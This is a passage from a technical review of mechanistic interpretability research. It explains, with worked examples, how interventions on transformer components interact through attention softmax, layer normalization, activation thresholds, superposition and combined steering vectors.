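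Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on the language model Pythia-12B with the Barcelona prompt, taking the replacement activations from a prompt about Beijing and China. They ranked the components by true effect and by estimated effect. The uncorrected method gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large true effects. In many of these cases, the replacement substantially changed an attention weight, as saturation predicts. Correcting the softmax removed most of these false negatives. The full method, AtP\*, also corrects for cases where a component's direct effect on the outcome and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. They used a handful of prompt pairs and two small sets of prompts, and tested how well the method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates the sizes of the effects.

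The correction makes the estimate for one query or key more accurate, but it can't reveal the redundancy in the twelve-token example, because lowering one of the two scores really does reduce the weight on the answer by only 0.03. Another method in the same paper would do better. It patches random sets of components, including each one with probability p, and compares the average outcome when a given component is patched with the average when it isn't. If components interact only in pairs, the difference is the component's own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. With p = 0.5 and only the two answer scores in play, each score gets an estimate of −0.03 + 0.5 × (−0.74) = −0.40. Kramár and colleagues count the interaction term as a flaw because it biases the estimate of a single patch's effect, but here it reveals that the two scores are redundant.

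### Interactions between layers

Most studied pairs of interventions act in different layers, so the second component reads a stream that the first intervention has already changed. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) tries to find how large the resulting interaction can get. He writes the interaction between two ablations in different layers as an integral of mixed second derivatives, like the one for added vectors, and looks for limits on the quantities inside it. One missing limit was on how strongly a change in an attention head's input affects its output.

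For a small change to the normalized stream uⱼ at an earlier position j, with the query held fixed, the head's output changes according to the matrix

∂o/∂uⱼ = wⱼW_V + wⱼ(vⱼ − o)(W_Kᵀq)ᵀ/√d

The first term is the effect of changing the token's value, which the head passes on in proportion to the token's weight, wⱼ. The second is the effect of changing the token's key, which changes wⱼ and so moves the head's output, o, toward or away from vⱼ. Softmax saturates when wⱼ is close to zero or one. Near zero, both terms are small. Near one, o is almost equal to vⱼ, so the second term is close to zero and the output responds almost entirely to changes in the value.

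The matrix in this formula contains the query, the weight and the head's current output, so an intervention that changes any of these also changes the effect of a second intervention on uⱼ. In an affine component the matrix would be constant, so this interaction would not occur.

The size of the matrix (its largest stretching factor) is at most

wⱼ‖W_V‖ + wⱼ‖vⱼ − o‖·‖W_K‖·‖q‖/√d

Khemais compared this limit with measured changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. The test applied 24 random perturbations at each of twelve sites (six heads, with two token positions each). No measured change exceeded the limit, which was 12 to 111 times larger than the biggest one. This mainly checks the algebra, because random directions in a space of 1,536 dimensions seldom come close to the direction that a head amplifies most, so the measurements probably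 understate the true size of the matrix. A simpler version of the limit, which needs only the trained weights, was too large by a factor of about 170,000 at the median site.

So far the result covers only a single layer and a change at a single token. Bounding the interaction between distant layers would require multiplying such factors across all the layers in between, and Khemais leaves open whether the product would still be useful. A complete bound would also have to account for the curvature of the layers after the second ablation. No useful theoretical bound yet exists on how strongly two interventions in different layers can interact.

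These interactions are easy to measure. Khemais first examined five small four-layer transformers trained only on an artificial lookup task. When he ablated components in two or more layers, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate layers' effects by a median of 0.59 logits. He then tested the Qwen model on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the right name. He measured the difference between the logits of the two names. For each of five pairs of names, he searched all 336 heads and 28 MLPs for up to six components that together were responsible for the behaviour. Three of the five resulting sets contained both a head and an MLP, and in each of those he zeroed the output of one head and one MLP, first separately and then together.

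| Names | Size of the interaction, relative to the two separate effects | Joint effect compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.124 | larger |
| Alice and Bob | 0.327 | larger |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.066 | smaller |

The middle column shows the size of the interaction divided by the sum of the sizes of the two separate effects. Khemais looked for a rule to predict the sign of the interaction from the separate effects but found none, and he argues that there is no reason to expect a simple one.

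The measurements cover only three pairs of components in one model, and each pair is simply the first head and the first MLP that the search found. They also don't show how much of the interaction comes from attention. For Mary and John and for Alice and Bob, the MLP was in layer 22 or 23 and the head in layer 25, so zeroing the head's output erases any change that zeroing the MLP had made to it. This produces an interaction whether or not the head's softmax is saturated. For Sarah and Tom, the head was in layer 19 and the MLP in layer 22, with further attention, normalization and MLP operations in between.

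## Interactions created by layer normalization

Before an attention head or MLP reads the residual stream, a normalization step divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, called the normalization denominator. Since every entry of the stream affects its length, an intervention that lengthens the stream weakens everything else that the next component reads. The same division happens just before the logits are computed, so measuring a logit difference does not remove this source of interaction.

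### What normalization computes

Let x be the stream at one token position, with n entries. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced the operation

LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/D + b, where D = √((1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² + ε).

Here μ is the average of the entries, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, g and b are a learned gain and offset, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many newer models use a simpler version from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which doesn't subtract the average:

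RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x/D, where D = √((1/n) Σxᵢ² + ε).

Subtracting the average is linear, and applying the gain and offset is affine, so neither can make two added vectors interact. Only the division by D is nonlinear, so holding D at a recorded value makes the whole operation affine.

If we ignore ε, doubling x doubles D, so the output doesn't change. Normalization therefore keeps the direction of the stream and discards its length. Before the gain, the squares of the output's entries always sum to n, so one part of the normalized stream can grow only if another shrinks. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that the gain stretches the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid.

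The original transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition. According to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), later versions moved the operation to the input of each attention and MLP block and added one more after the final layer:

z = x + head₁(LN(x)) + head₂(LN(x)) + …

x′ = z + MLP(LN(z))

In this design the stream keeps its full length, and each block reads a normalized copy. A model with 28 layers normalizes the stream this way 57 times. *Peri-LN* (2025) notes that Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also normalize what each block adds to the stream, and reports that the stream can grow exponentially from layer to layer when only the inputs are normalized. A steering vector of length 10 is half as long as a stream of length 20 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200, so the same vector can have very different effects at different layers.

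### A vector with no effect of its own

Suppose a component divides a three-entry stream by its Euclidean length and reads the first entry of the result. (RMS normalization would multiply every readout below by √3.) The stream starts at (0, 4, 0). Intervention A adds 3 to the first entry, and intervention B adds 12 to the third.

| Intervention | Stream | Length | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
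| A | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.60 |
| B | (0, 4, 12) | 12.65 | 0 |
| Both | (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 0.23 |

B has no effect alone, yet it removes more than 60% of A's effect, so I = −0.37. B adds nothing to the entry that the component reads and is at right angles to both A and the original stream, so it only makes the stream longer. An experimenter who saw only the readouts might wrongly conclude that B controls whether the network acts on A. If the experimenter held the length at its starting value of 4, the readout with A would be 0.75 with or without B, and the interaction would disappear. Neuroscientists model suppression between neurons with an operation similar to layer normalization, called divisive normalization.

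The interaction depends strongly on the lengths of the vectors. If A and B are a tenth as long, A alone raises the readout by 0.075, an eighth of its previous effect, but the interaction shrinks more than 100-fold, to −0.003. Adding a short vector at right angles to the stream barely changes the stream's length, and the mixed second derivative at the starting point is zero. If one vector becomes much longer than the rest of the stream, the normalized stream points almost entirely along it, and the other vector has little effect on its direction. This may be why the loss levelled off under very strong steering in the experiments of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

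The normalization denominator divides every logit difference, so it doesn't cancel when one logit is subtracted from another, as the softmax denominator does. Only taking the ratio of two logit differences removes it. In the example, the first entry divided by the second is 0.75 when A is present, with or without B. However, these ratios become unstable when the divisor is close to zero, and they cancel only the final normalization denominator, not those in earlier layers.

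### Neurons that work through the denominator

Some neurons in language models behave much as B does. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", last-layer neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and the matrix that produces the logits gives almost no weight to about a dozen of them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. When they lengthen the stream, the final normalization scales down all the logits together. This makes the model less confident but keeps the ranking of the tokens nearly the same.

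To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first with the denominator free to change and then with it held fixed. They tested six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the denominator fixed removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), which removes layer normalization from GPT-2 models, also supports this explanation.

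An entropy neuron that raises the final denominator by 10% multiplies every logit difference by 0.91, and does the same to the effect of any other intervention on those differences, provided that the other intervention doesn't change the denominator. This interaction is mechanical, since any vector with the same length and angle would produce it. But training probably shaped the neurons to use it, because training penalizes large weights and the neurons would be unlikely to keep their large weights without some benefit. Stolfo and colleagues found that the neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues a repeated sequence, which limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. A network can therefore learn to use a mechanical interaction for a single task, without any competing drives.

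### When an effect changes sign

Division by length can also reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose the stream has two entries and starts at (0, 4), and the component again reads the first entry after dividing by the length. A adds (3, 12) and B adds (8, 0).

| Intervention | Stream | Length | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| A | (3, 16) | 16.28 | 0.184 |
| B | (8, 4) | 8.94 | 0.894 |
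| Both | (11, 16) | 19.42 | 0.567 |

A raises the readout by 0.18 without B and lowers it by 0.33 with B, so I = −0.51. To see why, let Y be the readout before A, a₁ the amount that A adds to the first entry, and D and D′ the lengths before and after A. The change in the readout is

(D/D′ − 1)·Y + a₁/D′.

The first term is the loss from dividing what was already there by a larger number, and the second is what A contributes. Without B, Y is zero, so the first term is zero and A contributes 3/16.28 = 0.18. With B, A contributes 3/19.42 = 0.15, but the larger divisor reduces the existing readout of 0.894 by 0.48. In general, when A lengthens the stream, it lowers the readout if Y is greater than a₁/(D′ − D). With B present, this threshold is 3/10.47 = 0.29, far below 0.894.

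No increasing rescaling of the outcome can remove this interaction. An increasing function f preserves order, so f(0.184) is greater than f(0) and f(0.567) is less than f(0.894). On every such scale, A has a positive effect without B and a negative effect with B. In the two-option softmax, by contrast, switching to log-odds removed the interaction.

A reversal rules out one simple explanation, in which the network adds up a score and passes it through an increasing curve. But it isn't necessarily much better evidence of arbitration than an ordinary interaction, because the component in this example has no learned parameters and doesn't compare A with B. An interaction can also survive rescaling without a reversal. In the three-entry example, B's own effect is zero and A's effect is smaller with B than without it, whichever scale is used.

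### Self-repair through the denominator

When researchers ablate part of a language model, the output often changes less than the part's own contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) studied the same effect in individual attention heads on ordinary training text and traced part of it to the final normalization.

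They define a head's direct effect as the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the denominator at its original value. Self-repair is the difference between what happens to the logit after an ablation and what happens to the direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

For example, if a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda mostly used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and found self-repair in many later heads. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubt it has a single explanation. On some tokens it exceeded the direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

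Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel, so no other component reads the output of a last-layer head. Only the final normalization can respond to its removal. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit as

Δlogit = (D/D′ − 1)·logit + (D/D′)·ΔDE,

where D and D′ are the denominators before and after the ablation. This is the same formula as in the sign reversal, but here the denominator usually shrinks, so D/D′ is above one and the existing logit grows. Suppose that the correct token leads another by 10 logits and a head contributes 0.5 of that lead. If D/D′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the lead by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5.

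This makes two unrelated components look like each other's backup when measured by I. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the first entry of a stream that is otherwise (0, 4), and the outcome is the first entry divided by the stream's length. The outcome is 0.83 with both heads, 0.60 with either one and 0 with neither. Ablating one head therefore lowers the outcome by 0.23 and ablating both lowers it by 0.83, so I = −0.37. When one head is ablated, the other still writes the same vector, but its contribution rises from 0.42 to 0.60 because the stream is shorter.

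Rushing and Nanda measured how the layer normalization denominator changed when they ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The denominator shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, on 98.75% when they replaced the head's output with its average, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They suggest that the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, especially when several components favour the same token, so removing it shortens the stream. A replacement output is unlikely to point that way and restore the lost length. When they zeroed a different head in the same layer, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting that token.

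They estimated the size of the effect across models by subtracting the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair and attributing the remainder to normalization. For each token, they expressed this remainder as a percentage of the ablated head's direct effect and clipped it to between 0 and 100%. The average over the top 2% of tokens was around 30% in many layers.

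The paper describes the 30% as a directional estimate, because without the limits the percentages took extreme values. The same average could also arise if normalization more than offset the direct effect on 30% of the tokens and did nothing on the rest. Replacing negative values with zero also raises the average. If normalization offset 60% of the direct effect on half the tokens and added 60% to the loss on the other half, the limited average would be 30% and the true average zero. The paper also sometimes calls the figure a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If normalization restores 0.3 of a direct effect of 1.0 and total self-repair is 0.5, that is 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the self-repair. The experiments show clearly that the denominator contributes to self-repair, but not precisely how much.

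Much of the rest comes from small numbers of neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they examined. The responsible neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

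In this example, the logit contribution is 0.3 with nothing ablated, 1.0 with only the neuron ablated, and 0 with the head or both ablated. So I = −0.7 even if the neuron's response is linear, because ablating the neuron removes its response to the head.

Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, in which the stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. If one head doesn't make its usual correction, the error stays in the stream, where a later head can still respond to it. They support this with heads whose direct effect fell when the head's own output was added to its input. That addition also changes the normalization denominator at the head's input, which could explain part of the fall. They note as evidence against the hypothesis that some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to show self-repair.

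Some researchers first assumed that self-repair in models was intentional, but came to see the part due to normalization as a side effect of ablation changing the length of the residual stream. They recommend either freezing the normalization denominator or avoiding zero ablation.

### Later checks on other kinds of compensation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether the final denominator could explain compensation in a task where models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer, many other neurons that had pushed the output away from the correct verdict did so less or began to push toward it.

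If only the denominator had changed, every neuron's contribution would have been multiplied by D/D′. Ahmad and colleagues measured this ratio on 50 pairs of statements in each of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.08 when they replaced the activations, and between 0.89 and 1.16 when they pushed them up to four times as far. For the three compensating neurons they examined in detail, the ratio could explain at most 4.5% of the change. In half of the cases, it predicted a change in the wrong direction.

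They also argue that multiplying a contribution by a positive ratio cannot change its sign, yet one Gemma neuron's contribution on true statements went from −1.42 to +1.22. This argument is compatible with the sign reversal in the two-entry example, where A itself more than doubled the length of the stream. In the experiment, intervening on the measured neuron changed the denominator by less than 1%, far too little to cause such a reversal.

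These results limit the role of the denominator in one kind of experiment but do not contradict Rushing and Nanda. Deleting a component usually shortens the stream, whereas replacing an activation with one from the opposite statement need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that a version of their experiment that deleted components would still need a frozen denominator as a control. They checked only the final normalization, so the divisions at the inputs of earlier blocks could still contribute.

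*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with other perturbations of the same size. It found that compensation depends on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the change. This doesn't rule out normalization as an explanation, because the normalization denominator also depends on the angle between the change and the stream. Removing a vector of length 2 that points along a stream of length 10 shortens the stream to 8, while adding a vector of length 2 at right angles lengthens it to 10.2.

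### A normalization step that weakened steering

Normalization can also limit a single steering vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning. In each run they trained one vector at one layer and left the model's weights unchanged. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, both when it samples its tokens and when it always picks the most likely one. Layers are numbered from zero.

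| Layer with the steering vector | Accuracy when sampling (%) | Accuracy with the most likely token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |

Vectors at layers 23 and 24 did much worse than those at neighbouring layers, especially with sampling. To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Accuracy largely recovered once they added the vector after layer 25's input normalization instead of before it. They conclude that this normalization limits what the vector can do.

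The denominator is a plausible cause, because a vector added before the division can gain influence only by reducing that of the rest of the stream. But a vector added after the input normalization also skips the learned gain, which may be small in the entries that matter, and goes directly into the attention heads instead of the stream. The experiment therefore shows that the problem arises at the normalization step, but not that the division causes it. Llama-3.1-8B had no comparable dip between neighbouring middle layers, so the problem may be specific to the Qwen model's weights.

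## Interactions created by thresholds and overlapping feature directions

Layer normalization makes interventions interact through the length of the whole stream. The units that take the normalized stream as input also make interventions interact, because each applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Two interventions often affect the same unit because the network's directions for different features overlap, so a change aimed at one feature also changes the inputs of units that respond to others.

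### Thresholds and ceilings

In a transformer, these units are the neurons of the MLP. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the normalized stream, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total, u. The ReLU function turns negative totals into zero. GELU, the function in GPT-2, multiplies u by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, which gives a smooth curve close to ReLU's. Tanh, common in older networks, levels off at −1 and 1. Many vision networks also use max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several inputs.

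| Unit and starting point | Interventions | Neither | A | B | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, u = −3 | Each adds 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| GELU, u = −1 | Each adds 1 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | +0.68 |
| Tanh, u = 0 | Each adds 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 | −0.56 |
| Max pooling, two inputs at 0 | A adds 3 to the first, B adds 3 to the second | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| ReLU, u = 0 | A adds 3, B subtracts 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

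In the first row, u has to rise by more than 3 before the neuron responds, so neither intervention has any effect alone. In the tanh row, either intervention brings the unit close to its maximum, so the other adds little. The sign of the interaction depends on the starting point, as it did in the two-option softmax. If u starts at −2 in the tanh row, the same two additions give I = +0.56.

In a network with constant curvature, doubling both interventions quadruples I. A ReLU behaves differently because all of its curvature is at the threshold. For the ReLU whose input starts at −3, I is 0 when each intervention adds 1, +1 when each adds 2, and +3 when each adds 3 or more. Two vectors can therefore show no interaction in a test at low strength but interact at twice that strength.

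Max pooling can produce an interaction of either sign. If A and B raise different inputs, and each would raise the output alone, the interaction is negative because the output is only the larger input. If both raise the same input, another input can act as a threshold and make the interaction positive. For example, suppose A and B each add 2 to an input that starts at 0, while another input stays at 3. The output is 3 with neither intervention, 3 with either one alone, and 4 with both, so I = +1.

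The last row of the table is the easiest to misread. B has no effect alone because the output is already zero, but it completely cancels A. Any large enough negative input to a ReLU has this effect, so the result doesn't establish that B represents a veto over A.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated neurons, which multiply a GELU-like function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. If intervention A raises one factor and intervention B raises the other, the product contains a cross term, as in attention, even when the neuron is far from any threshold.

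A neuron's interaction reaches the logits through its output weights. If the neuron lowers a logit, an interaction of +1 in its activation contributes negatively to the interaction on that logit. Two steering vectors usually change the inputs of thousands of neurons, whose interactions can add up or cancel, so the sign of I for the network can't be inferred from the curvature of the activation function alone.

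### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers often assume that each feature, when active, adds a vector in its own direction to the network's activations. A space with n dimensions can fit only n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

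Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how feature directions come to overlap in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

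The price is interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the recovered value of feature i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fᵢ is the feature's true value, wᵢ is its vector, bᵢ is a bias, and the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. If bᵢ is negative, the ReLU removes small amounts of interference. Sparse features make this cheap, because several of them seldom interfere at once.

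A threshold can create an interaction when several features overlap the same other feature. Suppose that features A and B each overlap feature C by 0.4, and that C's unit outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 0.5. Adding A or B alone raises the input to 0.4, so the output stays at 0. Adding both raises the input to 0.8, so the output is 0.3 and I = +0.3. Two steering vectors can interact in this way even if they are orthogonal and neither targets C. For example, a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, but each overlaps c = (0.4, 0.4, 0.82) by 0.4.

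In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and directions two corners apart have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose each unit has a bias of −0.31, just enough to remove the interference from one neighbour. If the two neighbours of feature C are active together, each at a strength of 1, they cancel most of each other's signal, and both of their units output 0. C's unit receives 0.62 and outputs 0.31, although C is absent. Two interventions that activate C's neighbours would therefore appear to produce a third concept, even though no computation combines their meanings.

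### Cross-talk without interaction

Interference is a form of cross-talk, which occurs when intervention A alone shifts the readout for B. A linear network can have cross-talk without interaction.

Take the unit vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Let the readout for B be the dot product of the network's state with b. If the state starts at zero, adding a gives a readout of 0.6, adding b gives 1, and adding both gives 1.6. Adding a raises B's readout by 0.6 whether or not b is present, so the interaction I is 0.

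If the cosine were −0.6, adding a would lower B's readout by 0.6, again with I = 0, although nothing in the network suppresses B.

### Removing overlapping directions

Ablating overlapping directions can produce an interaction even in a completely linear network. In this example, the state is a + b = (1.6, 0.8), with the same two vectors, and the output is the first coordinate. The table compares removing the state's entire component along a direction with subtracting the fixed vector.

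| Intervention | Readout, direction projected out | Readout, fixed vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.64 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| I | +0.96 | 0 |

In the middle column, the two interventions together remove the whole plane that contains a and b. The separate losses are 1.6 and 0.96, which sum to 2.56, but the joint loss is only 1.6, so the two features might seem redundant.

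The effects of projecting out a and b don't add, because both count the overlap between the two directions. The state has a component of 1.6 along b, of which 1.0 comes from b itself and 0.6 from a. Projecting out b removes all 1.6, including the 0.6 from a. Projecting out a likewise removes part of what b contributed. Subtracting a fixed vector removes the same amount whatever the state is, so the effects of separate subtractions add.

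A general formula shows what the interaction depends on. Let the state contain α units of a and β units of b, let c be their cosine, and let r be the vector that defines the readout. Then

I = c(β r·a + α r·b).

In the example, this is 0.6 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.96. The interaction is zero when the directions are at right angles, and any part of the state outside their plane has no effect on it. An experimenter can therefore calculate the interaction before running the rest of the network if the readout is linear.

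Removing the directions one after the other is different from removing the plane they span. Projecting out a and then b leaves the state (−0.384, 0.288), with a readout of −0.384. Projecting out b and then a leaves (0, −0.48), with a readout of 0. The interaction is 0.58 in the first order and 0.96 in the second. Neither order removes both directions completely, because the second projection puts back some of the first direction. Experimenters who report an interaction between two ablations therefore need to say whether they removed the whole plane or each direction separately and, if separately, in which order.

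### Two sources of inhibition

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) compares two explanations for why a trained network would have a negative input like B, which cancels A in the ReLU example. Inhibition may be necessary for the function the network computes, as when a banana detector must not respond to a duck's bill, which has a similar shape. Or it may only clean up interference from superposition.

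Since a ReLU discards negative values, an image that only inhibits a feature reveals little about the purpose of the inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues instead looked for images that both excite and inhibit a feature. They multiplied each earlier unit's activation by the slope of the feature with respect to that activation, then summed the positive and negative results separately. For a curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1, both sums were large for some images that contained a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and one at an opposing orientation in another.

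They then trained small networks on two functions whose correct computation they knew. The first function takes the absolute value of each of six numbers. A network with 12 hidden units can compute this exactly, without inhibition, by using one unit for the positive values and one for the negative values of each number. In the trained network with 12 units, each input excited only its own output. In networks with 10, 8 or 6 units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. The excitation of these outputs never exceeded the inhibition, so the networks still performed well.

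The second function was exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Its four values are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the function itself has an interaction of −2. Without superposition, one hidden feature detected that at least one input was on. Another detected that both were on and cancelled the first, so this inhibition is part of the task. With fewer hidden units, large amounts of irrelevant excitation and inhibition also appeared, as with the first function.

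A larger network that gave every feature its own dimension would still have the inhibition in XOR, but not the inhibition that filters interference. This distinction is clear but difficult to apply to a real network, because nobody knows in advance how the network should compute its features. The value of I doesn't distinguish the two kinds of inhibition, since both can produce the same four outputs.

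Hamblin and colleagues found only indirect evidence of superposition in InceptionV1. They reasoned that a feature in superposition should excite and inhibit many later units, so the same images should produce large opposing inputs to different units. For 20 random units in each layer, they selected an equal number of images per unit and divided the number of distinct images by the total number selected. This ratio is 1 if every unit has its own images and 0.05 if all 20 share the same ones. The ratio was close to 1 in every layer when they selected the images that activated each unit most, but it fell substantially in deeper layers when they selected the images with the largest total of excitation and inhibition.

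Superposition predicts this fall, since deeper layers are thought to have sparser features. But some images may produce larger activations throughout a layer, which would also make units share images. The ratio describes a whole layer, so it can't show whether a particular inhibitory connection serves the task or filters interference.

### When interference helps

Interference between features can be useful, so the network doesn't always have to remove it. If two features tend to occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, and the network can use this evidence when their directions overlap.

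In the simplest case, two features are always both present or both absent, and the network stores them in one dimension, each with a vector of length 0.71. The readout for either feature is half its own value plus half the other's, so each readout is 1 when both are present. Adding only one feature's vector gives 0.5 on both readouts. If each readout outputs only the amount above a threshold of 0.5, either vector alone gives 0 and both together give 0.5, so the interaction is I = +0.5.

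Prieto and colleagues prove a more general version for linear networks that compress and reconstruct their input. If the features are correlated enough that all their variation fits into the available dimensions, the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is exactly the part of the signal missing from the feature's own term. The overlapping solution also needs smaller weights. In m dimensions, its squared vector lengths sum to only m, whereas keeping d features apart with a ReLU requires vectors of length about one, whose squared lengths sum to about d. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours overlap.

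One test of this used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each training example recorded which words appeared in a passage, and a network with a ReLU had to reconstruct that record from a compressed version. When the compressed version had 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training used weight decay. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay in the direction of "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" cancelled.

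These networks only reconstruct lists of words, so it is uncertain how much of the result carries over to language models, though researchers have found similar clusters and circles there. The result means that the angle between two features can reflect how often they occur together in the training data. An interaction that comes from this overlap is still mechanical, but because the angles are learned, two related concepts may interact more than a random pair, even if there is no drive behind either of them.

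### What a drop in trait expression measures

Steering vectors for different traits also overlap, and several studies from 2026 tried to combine them. Most compare the expression of a trait under its own vector with its expression under two vectors. From the definition of I,

Y(AB) − Y(A) = (Y(B) − Y(0)) + I.

The change these studies report is therefore the cross-talk from B plus the interaction. Separating the two requires a run that applies only the second vector and measures the first trait.

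*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* compares ways of combining two steering vectors, each for a stylistic trait such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone. Another language model scored each trait and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. The table gives the average change in trait expression compared with using one vector.

| Method | Change, Qwen2.5-7B | Coherence, Qwen2.5-7B | Change, Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence, Llama-3.1-8B |
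|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalize, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average vectors of length one, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average vectors of length one, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Averaging two tuned vectors halves the strength of each, so trait expression would probably fall even without any interaction. The methods that use vectors of length one have a similar problem. Their shared strength gives each of two vectors roughly the average length of an untuned steering vector, while the strengths tuned for single traits could be several times higher. The lower strength may also explain why these methods kept the text coherent.

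Orthogonalizing removes the part of the second vector that lies along the first:

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂·v̂₁) v̂₁,

where v̂₁ is v₁ scaled to length one. With the vectors a and b from above, b becomes (0, 0.8). It no longer shifts the readout for A, but its effect on its own readout falls from 1 to 0.64. The first vector is unchanged, so a still shifts the readout for B by 0.6, and the result depends on which vector comes first. Orthogonalizing also leaves every threshold downstream in place, so it cannot guarantee that the two effects will add.

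The comparison between methods is less clear than it looks in the table. If two traits worked best at different layers, the study applied their vectors at those layers under all of the first three methods. The low coherence in these rows also complicates the comparison. Each vector's strength was tuned to keep the text coherent when that vector was used alone, so two together can push the model past the range in which it writes normally, which may itself lower the trait scores.

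### Vectors at different layers

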